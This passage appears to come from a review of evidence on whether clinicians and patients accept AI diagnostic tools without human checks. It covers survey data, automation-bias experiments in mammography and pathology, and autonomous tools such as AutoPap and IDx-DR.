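Readers who rated their own understanding of AI highly had a more positive view of AI in screening generally (a correlation of 0.50), but de Vries and colleagues found no significant link between self-rated understanding and approval of any of the four scenarios. General enthusiasm for AI therefore doesn't reliably show whether a reader wants it to clear mammograms.

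Doctors who order mammograms seem more willing to accept unchecked results. Hendrix, Hauber and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening: primary care provider preferences*, ran a discrete choice experiment with 91 primary care providers in the United States. The providers chose between hypothetical products with different features, and their choices showed how much each feature mattered to them. Of the providers, 76% accepted an AI that filtered out likely negatives without a radiologist confirming them.

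The analysis divided the respondents into three groups. For 41%, sensitivity mattered more than twice as much as any other feature. Another 24% wanted a radiologist to confirm every image. The remaining 35% gave most features similar weight. The first and third groups add up to 76%, the same share that accepted filtering, so those who accepted it probably include many people with no strong preference. The 76% figure is better evidence that few of these doctors would refuse such a tool than that most want one.

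Like the nine prostate clinicians, these respondents receive results and do not read the images. The two studies are compatible, because 76% falls well within the interval of 21% to 86%. People who never did the checking would plausibly find it easier to give up, but the comparison with screening readers is only suggestive, because the two groups worked in different countries and answered different kinds of question.

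Other choice studies don't vary whether a clinician checks the AI's result. von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, had German radiologists choose between tools that differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price. Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening*, gave 99 American clinicians eleven short scenarios. Two of these asked whether a radiologist should see the AI's report on a scan before looking at the images, after looking but before signing, or after signing. A radiologist read the scan under all three options. Such studies can help a company design a decision-support tool, but they can't show whether clinicians would let the tool clear cases.

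### Patients and the public

Surveys of patients and the public are much larger and show a clearer drop in acceptance. They are useful for comparison, but they don't measure clinicians' views.

Browning and colleagues also surveyed 130 members of prostate cancer support groups. Of these, 94% would be comfortable with AI assistance if a pathologist were responsible for the report. When the AI called a biopsy benign, 93% were comfortable if a pathologist double-checked the result, but 23% were comfortable without that check, even if the pathologist was confident in the AI. Both of these figures concern benign results, so the fall from 93% to 23% reflects the effect of the check better than the fall from 94% does.

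The share of patients comfortable with AI replacing the pathologist who gives a second opinion was in between, at 47%. One patient suggested sending out clear results instantly and having a pathologist look at the unclear ones, which is close to human-on-the-loop working.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, report that 80% of people in a Royal College of Radiologists survey supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. They cite a 2023 article on patients' perspectives, which came out before the survey took place. The figures match the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), which reports a December 2024 online poll of 1,021 British adults, who were members of the public rather than radiologists.

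Respondents were asked which of several statements came closest to their view. Of these, 39% said a radiologist should examine the scan with AI's help, and 36% said AI should work independently and a doctor should check its results afterwards. Another 5% chose AI without a radiologist, 13% chose doctors without AI, and 7% did not know. The 80% is the sum of the first three answers.

The 5% are therefore people who liked autonomous AI best, and others may have been willing to accept it. The same poll asked people to rate uses of AI one at a time. 54% were comfortable with AI analysing scans alongside a radiologist. About 37% were comfortable with AI analysing them instead of a radiologist, and nearly as many were uncomfortable. Acceptance still falls without the radiologist, but by much less than the gap between 80% and 5%.

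Two other large surveys also found strong support for AI working with a specialist and much less for AI alone. The first, *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (Lewis, Groarke and colleagues, 2025), asked a representative sample of UK adults about cancer diagnosis. The second, *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), covered patients at a breast clinic.

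| Who answered | With a clinician | Without a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 130 prostate support group members (Browning and colleagues) | 93% comfortable with a benign result that a pathologist double-checks | 23% comfortable with an unchecked benign result |
| 1,518 UK adults (Lewis and colleagues) | 97% support diagnosis by a pathologist with AI | 60% do not support cancer diagnosis by AI alone |
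| 1,534 breast clinic patients (*Patient perceptions and attitudes*) | 61% agree to a radiologist and AI reading their mammogram | 67% disagree with AI as the only reader |
| 1,021 British adults (Royal College of Radiologists) | 54% comfortable with AI analysing scans alongside a radiologist | About 37% comfortable with AI analysing them instead |

Studies differ on whether better accuracy would make up for the missing clinician. In the breast clinic survey, 66% of respondents would prefer a radiologist to review their images even if AI proved more accurate. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found patients more willing to trade a clinician for accuracy when they chose between hypothetical medical visits. Including a clinician raised the chance that they would choose a visit by 18 percentage points, while being told that the AI performed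 better than a specialist raised it by 33 points.

People may defend a principle when asked about it directly but give it up when choosing between options that combine several features. The stakes also differed, since one study concerned reading a mammogram and the other a medical visit. Neither result shows how a pathologist would weigh the same features, although the American primary care providers also gave accuracy more weight than most other features.

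### How widely do clinicians want to keep control?

People commonly want a human involved in diagnosis well beyond prostate and breast cancer. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) brought together 44 studies, with 689 people interviewed and another 402 in focus groups, including clinicians, patients, researchers and healthcare leaders. For instance, clinicians at an American hospital that used AI to detect sepsis saw it as playing a supporting role. Australian women broadly accepted AI in breast screening as long as humans stayed involved and the AI performed well.

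The synthesis shows that the wish for human oversight appears across countries and specialties, but not how strong it is. Kuo and colleagues included both tools meant to help clinicians and tools meant to replace them, and many participants were discussing AI that did not yet exist. Counting the studies that mention human oversight would not show how many people would refuse a tool without it.

Clinicians also mean different things by control. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (2024), every clinician thought AI should have a part in diagnostic decisions as long as clinicians kept the final say, but 47% of the data scientists thought AI should not be used for these decisions at all. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions, 16 of 20 professionals said an experienced clinician must oversee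 any decision on which AI advised.

A clinician can have the final say without checking the AI's work. One general practitioner in the second study would trust a properly approved tool without double-checking its output, because "you then sort of do away with the value of it". A survey limited to whether a clinician should make the final decision would not distinguish this doctor from one who intended to check every result.

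Some clinicians will also give up the final say on particular tasks. Of the health professionals interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* (2026), two thought full automation could be acceptable in some circumstances, while two wanted clinicians to make the final decision. An AI expert in the same study said that radiologists would like a tool to take over measuring tumours completely because the job is slow and tedious. The pathologists who were happy for AI to count cells felt similarly. Whether a clinician would accept AI without a human check can therefore depend on whether they imagine it measuring a tumour or diagnosing cancer.

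### From stated comfort to actual use

General support for AI is a weak guide to whether doctors use it. In the Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians* (2025), a survey of its members, 70% supported the wide introduction of AI tools in the NHS. Of the 571 who answered a question about their own practice, 37% used AI at least monthly, and 63% used it rarely or never. Limited access to the tools may partly explain this gap, as many doubted that the NHS had the digital infrastructure for AI.

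The law creates a bigger gap in the evidence on unchecked results. Nash and colleagues explain that a human must currently sign off every radiology report in the UK, so radiologists who would let AI report normal chest X-rays on its own can't do so. *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* (2025) reports that 75% of UK radiology departments use AI, most often to help radiologists find features on scans. Data from these departments can show whether radiologists use AI as decision support, but not whether people who say they would accept autonomous reporting would leave it switched on.

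A better questionnaire would not solve this problem. In *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess the Radiologists’ Views*, Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues (2024) tested questions about AI on 90 radiologists in Moscow. Those who answered again two weeks later gave similar answers, and scores correlated at 0.73 with the radiologists' own rating of their attitude on a simple scale. The questionnaire therefore measures attitudes fairly consistently, but both results rely on what radiologists said about themselves, and the team left the effect of attitudes on clinical decisions to later research.

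Stated comfort is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how many people will adopt one. When the same people are asked about two arrangements, their general liking or dislike of AI affects both answers, so the difference between the answers is better evidence about the arrangements than either answer alone. The breast screening readers' preferences, for example, suggest that a proposal to replace one of two readers would meet less resistance than one to replace both, but they don't show what share of readers would accept either change once a real tool was introduced.

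Acceptance would depend heavily on how good that tool was. De Vries's team described a tool that cleared mammograms "very likely to be normal", but did not say how many cancers it would miss. One reader explained, "Replies non-committal because I want to see the evidence first!" A clinician might reasonably agree to leave cases unread if the miss rate were low but refuse if it were higher. A better experiment would give pathologists a tool with a stated miss rate and vary only whether a pathologist checked the cases it called negative.

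Clinicians who receive reports may become comfortable with AI after it is adopted, so their comfort beforehand may not predict adoption. Eight of the nine in the prostate survey thought the pathologist should decide whether AI was appropriate. One wrote that, with suitable governance, they would be confident in the AI if the pathologists they knew and trusted were confident in it. If others agree, their acceptance of AI results on biopsies that no pathologist has read will depend largely on whether pathologists trust the tool first.

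## Do clinicians trust AI when the decision stays with them, and is that trust well placed?

When clinicians keep the final decision, some disbelieve an AI tool whenever it contradicts them, while others sometimes trust it when it is wrong and make mistakes they would not have made alone.

### Believing the AI only when it agrees

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 teleradiologists in one American network, who read scans remotely for hospitals. The survey asked about an AI tool that marks possible bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The radiologists could see its marks as they read, but they interpreted every scan themselves and remained responsible for the result.

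Of the 65 respondents, 51% said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two (3%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Fewer than a third would recommend keeping it, and one asked for AI to be removed completely.

False alarms seem to be the main reason. Fewer than one in five respondents found the false alarm rate acceptable, and many blamed harmless calcium deposits or blurring from movement. Only 11% said the tool had shortened their reading time. Having the final say also left 32% feeling legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI.

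If a radiologist accepted the tool's result only when it matched her own, her diagnoses would be the same as without it. The tool could still make her more confident, but that confidence would be misplaced whenever both had missed the same bleed. The tool could also move urgent scans up the queue, as a few respondents suggested.

A radiologist can distrust an AI tool's mark on a scan and still take a second look because of it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding and she misses 5 of them. The tool marks 4 of those 5, but also wrongly marks 90 of the 900 normal scans. She now has 94 marks on scans she had thought were clear, and 90 of them are false alarms. She is right to doubt any one of these marks, but if she ignores them all, she will miss 4 bleeds she could have caught.

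Low trust in a tool's objections can therefore be reasonable even when the objections are worth checking. In the survey, 35% of respondents thought the AI made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, but only 3% trusted it when it disagreed with them. Whether checking is worth the time depends on how many bleeds the tool catches that the radiologist missed. Several respondents said it mostly found obvious bleeds they would have seen anyway. A third of all respondents, and 12 of the 23 specialists in brain imaging, thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits.

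### From resistance to reliance

Radiologists who are more positive about AI also base their trust on more than control. For *From resistance to reliance* (2026), Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI in clinical work or research. Eleven were generally positive about it and five had mixed feelings. Even the positive ones often talked about what AI might do in future rather than what it does now.

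Fifteen of the 18 radiologists raised the need to keep human oversight, but even more (17) said accuracy and reliability were important to their trust. All 18 said speed affected whether they would use a tool. Sixteen said it mattered which institution had developed the AI, and ten were influenced by colleagues' opinions.

Half of the clinicians liked the idea of AI as a second reader, but most wanted the AI's results to be available instantly or already visible when they opened the scan, which would make it harder to form their own view first.

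Seven worried that radiologists would come to depend on AI too much, especially when screening normal scans or working under time pressure. They usually described this as a problem for the future. One radiologist instead expected that trying to catch the AI's mistakes would make them more alert.

Clinicians can also accept part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored the advice throughout, and some took at least part of it in every decision. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, or "negotiated" by following one part and changing or delaying another. Explanations made clinicians more confident in the AI but did not appear to make them follow its advice more often. A cancer diagnosis has fewer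 parts than a treatment plan, so partial acceptance may be less common in pathology.

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

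| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. All of them were free to choose any rating.

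These figures do not show how much harm AI would do in a clinic. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI was also simulated, and the figures do not carry over directly to practice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that an earlier experiment by Gaube and co-authors found that wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

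AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment in which a University of Nottingham team tested a commercial AI tool. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases alone and then again with the AI six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI.

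In 14 cases without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, however, readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it (specificity rose from 21% to 39%). The team suggests that readers may dismiss false marks but are more easily misled when the AI marks nothing. But every reader did the unaided round first, so they may simply have become less willing to call women back for more tests by the second round, which would also have lowered their sensitivity and raised their specificity.

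Eye-tracking gives some support to the team's explanation. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often, at 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. The length of each fixation also differed very slightly. AuntMinnie reports this difference for missed cancers, but the team's conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports it for false alarms.

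AI can also direct attention usefully. Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening* describes a study in which Gommers and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they also spent more time on the areas the AI had marked and less on the rest of the breast. Some of the English pathologists had worried about this kind of shift, because a cancer may lie outside the marked areas.

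Pathologists make similar mistakes, although the figures look much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. Their performance generally improved with AI, but the study also found an automation bias rate of 7%, meaning that participants gave up a correct estimate because of inaccurate AI advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. More experienced participants depended less on the AI.

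*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports even less harm. The team that developed the model ran a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung cases with and without its help. In the first half, before anyone switched conditions, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high with AI. Accuracy got worse with AI in 0.6% of assisted readings, and in 0.2% a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

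The 0.2% figure and the mammography results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians adopt half of its errors, it misleads them in only 1% of cases. In the mammography study, Dratsch and colleagues made the advice wrong in 30% of the main set and measured how readers handled those errors. The lung trial's 0.2% is a share of all assisted readings, including the many in which the AI was right. A low overall figure is good news for the average patient, but it does not show that pathologists are good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

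Self-reports are unlikely to settle the question, because people can't easily report a change in attention they haven't noticed. Only 6% of the teleradiologists said they looked less carefully at a scan after a negative AI result, but they used a different tool from the Nottingham readers, and a less trusted tool may well have less influence.

The teleradiologists' distrust and the mammography readers' errors may also have the same explanation. A radiologist has to form a first impression before she can reject advice that conflicts with it. In both mammography experiments, the readers could see the AI's output while they were still making up their minds. And when the AI and the radiologist both miss a bleed, there is no conflict to alert her.

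### Who should read first?

If this explanation is right, clinicians should be harder to mislead when they commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's results and could change their answers.

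The AI gave each finding a confidence score and showed a red flag if the score was 60% or higher. A finding that scored 59% was hardly different from one that scored 61%, so any sudden jump in radiologists' answers at the cutoff was probably due to the flag. Among radiologists who saw the AI from the start, the share marking a finding as present rose from 20% just below the cutoff to 48% just above it. Among those who answered before seeing the AI, it rose from 25% to 40%. The flag influenced both groups, but it had a stronger effect on radiologists who had not already answered.

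| Result | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy across all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Findings missed when the AI was right* | 11% | 8% |
| Findings missed when the AI was wrong* | 27% | 25% |

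*Only for findings on which the team expected radiologists to disagree least.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Marking every finding as absent would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group was. The rows that separate right from wrong advice are more informative. Seeing the AI's advice first raised radiologists' accuracy by 2 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4 when it was wrong. On these figures, seeing it first would raise accuracy overall if the AI was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, and most tools that hospitals would consider exceed that ratio.

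But a missed finding and a false alarm lower accuracy equally. The group that answered first missed slightly fewer findings whether the AI was right or wrong, which would matter more in cancer diagnosis. All of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in a study of 19 people. The order also made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists marked 67% of the urgent findings flagged by the AI if they saw its output from the start and 65% if they answered first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

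Radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's revised only 5% of the answers that differed from it. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found the AI less useful. Recording a provisional diagnosis protected them from some bad advice but also made them less open to good advice. It took no extra time, as both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray.

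The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, who had also answered first, rejected most of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. Answering first does not fully protect clinicians from bad advice either. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, some pathology experts gave up correct estimates they had made before seeing the AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI results. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The paper suggests that this may be "passive reassurance", in which a reader feels surer without examining the image again.

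Showing radiologists AI results while they read a scan does not always change their assessments much. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, radiologists were about as consistent in their own scoring with the AI as without it. Trainees scored the likelihood of cancer higher with the AI, but the risk categories they assigned did not change significantly.

Seeing AI results before or during the reading is convenient and can guide a clinician's search, but she may never form a view of her own. If she sees them afterwards, she may defend her own view too stubbornly. In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, Casu (2026) recommends that pathologists record their own assessment first, but calls this only a "plausible strategy". Casu is the chief medical officer of a company that makes AI software for pathology. None of these later studies assigned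 clinicians to see the results at different times and compared the effects, so the experiment with veterinary radiologists is still the more direct test, although it was small.

Another approach is to hide the advice that is most likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians assessed hospital patients with acute respiratory failure without AI, with all of its predictions, or with the potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more diagnoses. A hospital that most wants to avoid missed diagnoses might therefore not want this safeguard.

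### An experiment on control and accuracy

Giving people control can make them more willing to use an algorithm without improving their decisions. Goto, Barberio and Saligan (2026) write in *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* that human-in-the-loop AI designs increase acceptance but "do not necessarily improve decision accuracy". Accuracy fell in the non-medical experiment they cite, which is a slightly worse result than their wording suggests.

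In that experiment, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American school pupils had done in a maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each pupil and chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or another person. The researchers told them both sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

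Participants who could not change the model's estimates chose to use the model 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the estimates raised this share by 7 percentage points. The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points compared with 17.4 for the unadjusted estimates. But those who could adjust the estimates rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 for those who could not.

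They were also poor at spotting the worst estimates. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the ones with large errors. They changed most of the estimates, so passive approval does not explain this.

These results apply only partly to pathologists. The participants were not experts, and they saw the same information as the model, so they could not have learned from rereading a pupil's profile that the pupil did much better than it suggested. But a pathologist can look at the tissue, read the patient's history and order another stain, so she may be able to spot an error that the AI can't. The acceptance result is also limited because participants chose between a model and another person's estimate, and could not rely on their own judgment alone.

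The experiment shows that feeling in control is poor evidence of a good decision. People were more confident in predictions they had adjusted, even though their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. A clinician who trusts an AI tool because she can overrule it may be making the same mistake, unless she can also tell when she should overrule it.

### Does a human check catch the AI's errors?

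Five radiology societies wrote in a 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies cast doubt on whether humans and AI will catch each other's errors. The expectation that clinicians will catch the AI's errors is one argument for keeping them involved. A sceptic could reply that their involvement mainly reassures patients and the clinicians themselves.

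The Nottingham results support both sides to some extent. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found about 71% on their own and 39% when they used the AI. Seeing the AI's results cut the share they found by nearly half, but without a human reader, all of these cancers would have been missed. The benefit of human review could be larger or smaller in a clinic, because the test contained far more cancers and AI errors than readers would normally see.

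Finding some of the AI's errors is not enough to make a human check improve accuracy, because clinicians also overrule the AI when it is right. The veterinary study shows how this can happen. When radiologists saw the AI from the start, they gave the right answer for 62% of the findings it got wrong, and the wrong answer for 4% of those it got right. If *e* is the share of findings that the AI gets wrong, the human check improves accuracy only when

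0.62 × *e* > 0.04 × (1 − *e*),

which means that the AI must be wrong more than about 6% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the radiologists would do more harm than good by this measure. For radiologists who answered first, the threshold is about 8%, because they corrected more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its right answers.

Across all findings, the AI's accuracy was 94%, higher than that of either group of radiologists using it. It missed 9% of the urgent findings, while the two groups missed 14% and 15%. The team had deliberately chosen X-rays that radiologists tend to disagree about, and it counted a finding as present if at least half of an expert panel had seen it, so some of the radiologists' apparent errors may have been reasonable disagreements. Still, the result shows why evidence that clinicians do better with AI than without it does not establish that they do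 better than the AI alone. The lung pathology trial compared only pathologists with and without AI, so it leaves that second question open.

Clinicians are more likely to catch an AI's errors when they have information that it lacks. They are also more likely to do so if they are experienced, form their own view before seeing the AI's result, and can verify that result quickly, as they can with a cell count or a marked area.

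Clinicians are a weaker check on the AI when they depend on it most. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, cites a study in which an AI pathology assistant improved performance overall but led users to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. It also cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A general warning may therefore do little to help a clinician recognise a particular mistake.

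Small AI errors can also mislead clinicians. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps of the areas behind its result. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. Radiologists often followed the wrong ratings, and according to the article, an explanation can make an error more convincing. The heatmaps also had benefits, especially for less experienced readers, so removing them would have drawbacks.

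Clinicians and AI may not make their errors independently. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* summarises an experiment by Edström and co-authors in which 20 operators performed ultrasound scans on the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Operators were right about whether to recommend a biopsy 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. An operator who captures a poor image may cause the AI to err and then treat its result as a second opinion. A badly stained slide can similarly lead both a pathologist and an AI tool to err, although the pathologist may notice the problem and ask for a new slide.

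The pathologists in Articulate Pro said the AI was most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it had flagged nothing. Automation bias could also do the most harm in these cases, because the AI leaves no mark for anyone to check when it misses a cancer. A pathologist can still find that cancer if she looks at the whole slide before accepting the AI's negative result. If she looks less closely because of that result, she still makes the final decision but loses much of her ability to correct the AI.

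## What happened where AI tools act on cases first?

When an AI tool clears a case on its own, no clinician checks for mistakes. Regulators have allowed tools to work this way with cervical smears, diabetic eye disease and chest X-rays, and since September 2026 with screening mammograms in Europe. A large Swedish trial has tested a more limited role for AI, deciding how many radiologists read each mammogram. Unlike opinion surveys, these uses could show how clinicians behave when a real tool acts first, but researchers have mostly measured how well the tools find disease.

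### Cervical smears

In pathology, experience with cleared cases goes back to the 1990s. In a Pap test, a clinician takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches the stained slide for abnormal cells. The review *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* lists staff shortages, ergonomic problems and the consequences of false negatives among the reasons for automating this search.

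NeoPath made AutoPap, a machine that analysed Pap smear slides. According to Citeline's *In Brief*, it was first approved to recheck slides that technicians had called negative. NeoPath then asked for permission to let it read slides first and leave some with no manual reading. A panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected this in September 1996. The Gray Sheet's *Neopath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported that, after NeoPath submitted more data, the panel backed it by eight votes to none, with conditions. The FDA (1998) approved the new use that May.

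Under a later FDA approval, reproduced on PubAnnotation, AutoPap could file up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing "no further review", and it selected at least 15% for a second manual review. Of 1,000 slides, a laboratory might therefore leave 250 unread, read the other 750, and reread at least 150 of those. That is at least 900 readings, or at most 10% fewer than reading every slide once. A laboratory that already reread some of its negative slides by hand would have saved more.

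Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Overall, AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than current practice. But a second manual review can catch abnormalities that the first reader missed, so a laboratory could find more disease in total even if some of its unread slides were abnormal. Cytotechnologists deciding whether to trust the machine with unread slides would need to know how many of those slides were abnormal, which they can't work out from the overall result.

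The approvals show what laboratories could do with AutoPap, but not how many left slides unread. A rival design, the ThinPrep Imaging System, kept a person looking at at least part of every slide. The computer picks out 22 small areas of the slide, according to Innolitics' *ThinPrep (R) Imaging System*. The cytotechnologist examines those areas and goes over the whole slide only if she finds something abnormal, so she may never see most of it.

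*Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* credits interactive systems of this kind with reducing fatigue and improving job satisfaction, but warns that users may resist them at first, especially if the areas the machine selects are not the most useful for diagnosis. Cytotechnologists can notice poor selections because they look at the selected areas, but they would have no similar way to notice that a machine was filing the wrong slides.

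A British trial tested both designs. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared automation-assisted reading with manual reading for women aged 25 to 64 in Manchester. It used the ThinPrep system and FocalPoint, AutoPap's successor, which also had a "no further review" category. The main outcome was sensitivity in detecting precancerous changes of at least moderate severity, confirmed in tissue samples, and automation-assisted reading was significantly less sensitive. Since its cost-effectiveness was also uncertain, *MAVARIC* found no justification for introducing it.

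Yet the NHS Cervical Screening Programme then approved FocalPoint's "no further review" technology, citing the same trial, according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*. The two decisions may be compatible, because the loss of sensitivity concerned automation-assisted reading, and the trial examined the reliability of "no further review" separately. Trinity College Dublin's slide presentation *Improvement Potential of Computer Assisted Screening Technology* similarly says that the trial found no advantage in computer-assisted screening but that "no further review" deserved more investigation. If so, MAVARIC's main warning was about tools that direct a person's attention, and keeping a person involved had not prevented the loss of sensitivity.

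England has since switched to testing samples first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, and laboratories examine the cells only if the test is positive. These slides contain more abnormalities, so a tool with the same accuracy would clear a smaller share of them, and each cleared slide would be more likely to contain a missed abnormality.

Newer AI may still revive the idea of excluding normal slides before anyone reads them. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* covers 700,000 women in China and reports that cytologists confirmed over 99% of the AI's normal results. The paper suggests that AI could exclude most women with normal cells this way. However, agreement with a cytologist is weaker evidence than a tissue sample, and high agreement on normal results is easier to achieve when most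 women are healthy.

Under proposals for England, people would still make the diagnosis. The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* describes a model in which AI cuts the staff time spent reviewing and reporting slides by almost 70%, while experts still make the final decisions. The saving presumably depends on experts looking at less of each slide. MAVARIC's results are a reason to test that carefully, even though today's AI is very different from the systems it evaluated.

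### Diabetic eye disease in primary care

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the FDA authorised the tool in April 2018 for use in primary care, with no clinician interpreting the images. The article calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, although the FDA had let AutoPap file slides without human review twenty years earlier.

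A primary care doctor who can't interpret retinal photographs would otherwise send the patient to someone who can. The system gives her an answer she couldn't have produced herself, without taking over any of her own work. She still needs to trust it, because she can't check the result and a patient whose disease is missed could lose some sight, but she couldn't check a specialist's reading either. The system takes over work from the specialist or trained grader, who may have no say in whether the primary care clinic uses it.

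This makes eye disease a good test of why clinicians hesitate over cases that no clinician reads. If they mainly dislike losing control of their own work, primary care doctors should accept the system more readily than the people who used to read the photographs, but both groups should hesitate if the main worry is that nobody will catch an error. The closest evidence is the American survey in which 76% of primary care providers accepted AI that filtered out likely negative mammograms without a radiologist. This fits the first explanation, but those providers were choosing between hypothetical products.

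Doctors' trust in LumineticsCore would be easier to judge from how often they refer patients to an eye specialist despite a negative result, since this is about the only way they can act on a doubt. Sales or usage figures alone would be weaker evidence. A clinic might buy the system because patients keep missing their eye appointments, or stop using it because the camera is awkward, whether or not its doctors trust the results. Published evidence on how often doctors make such referrals seems to be lacking.

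### Breast screening with fewer readers

In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

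*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. They then counted interval cancers, which are breast cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

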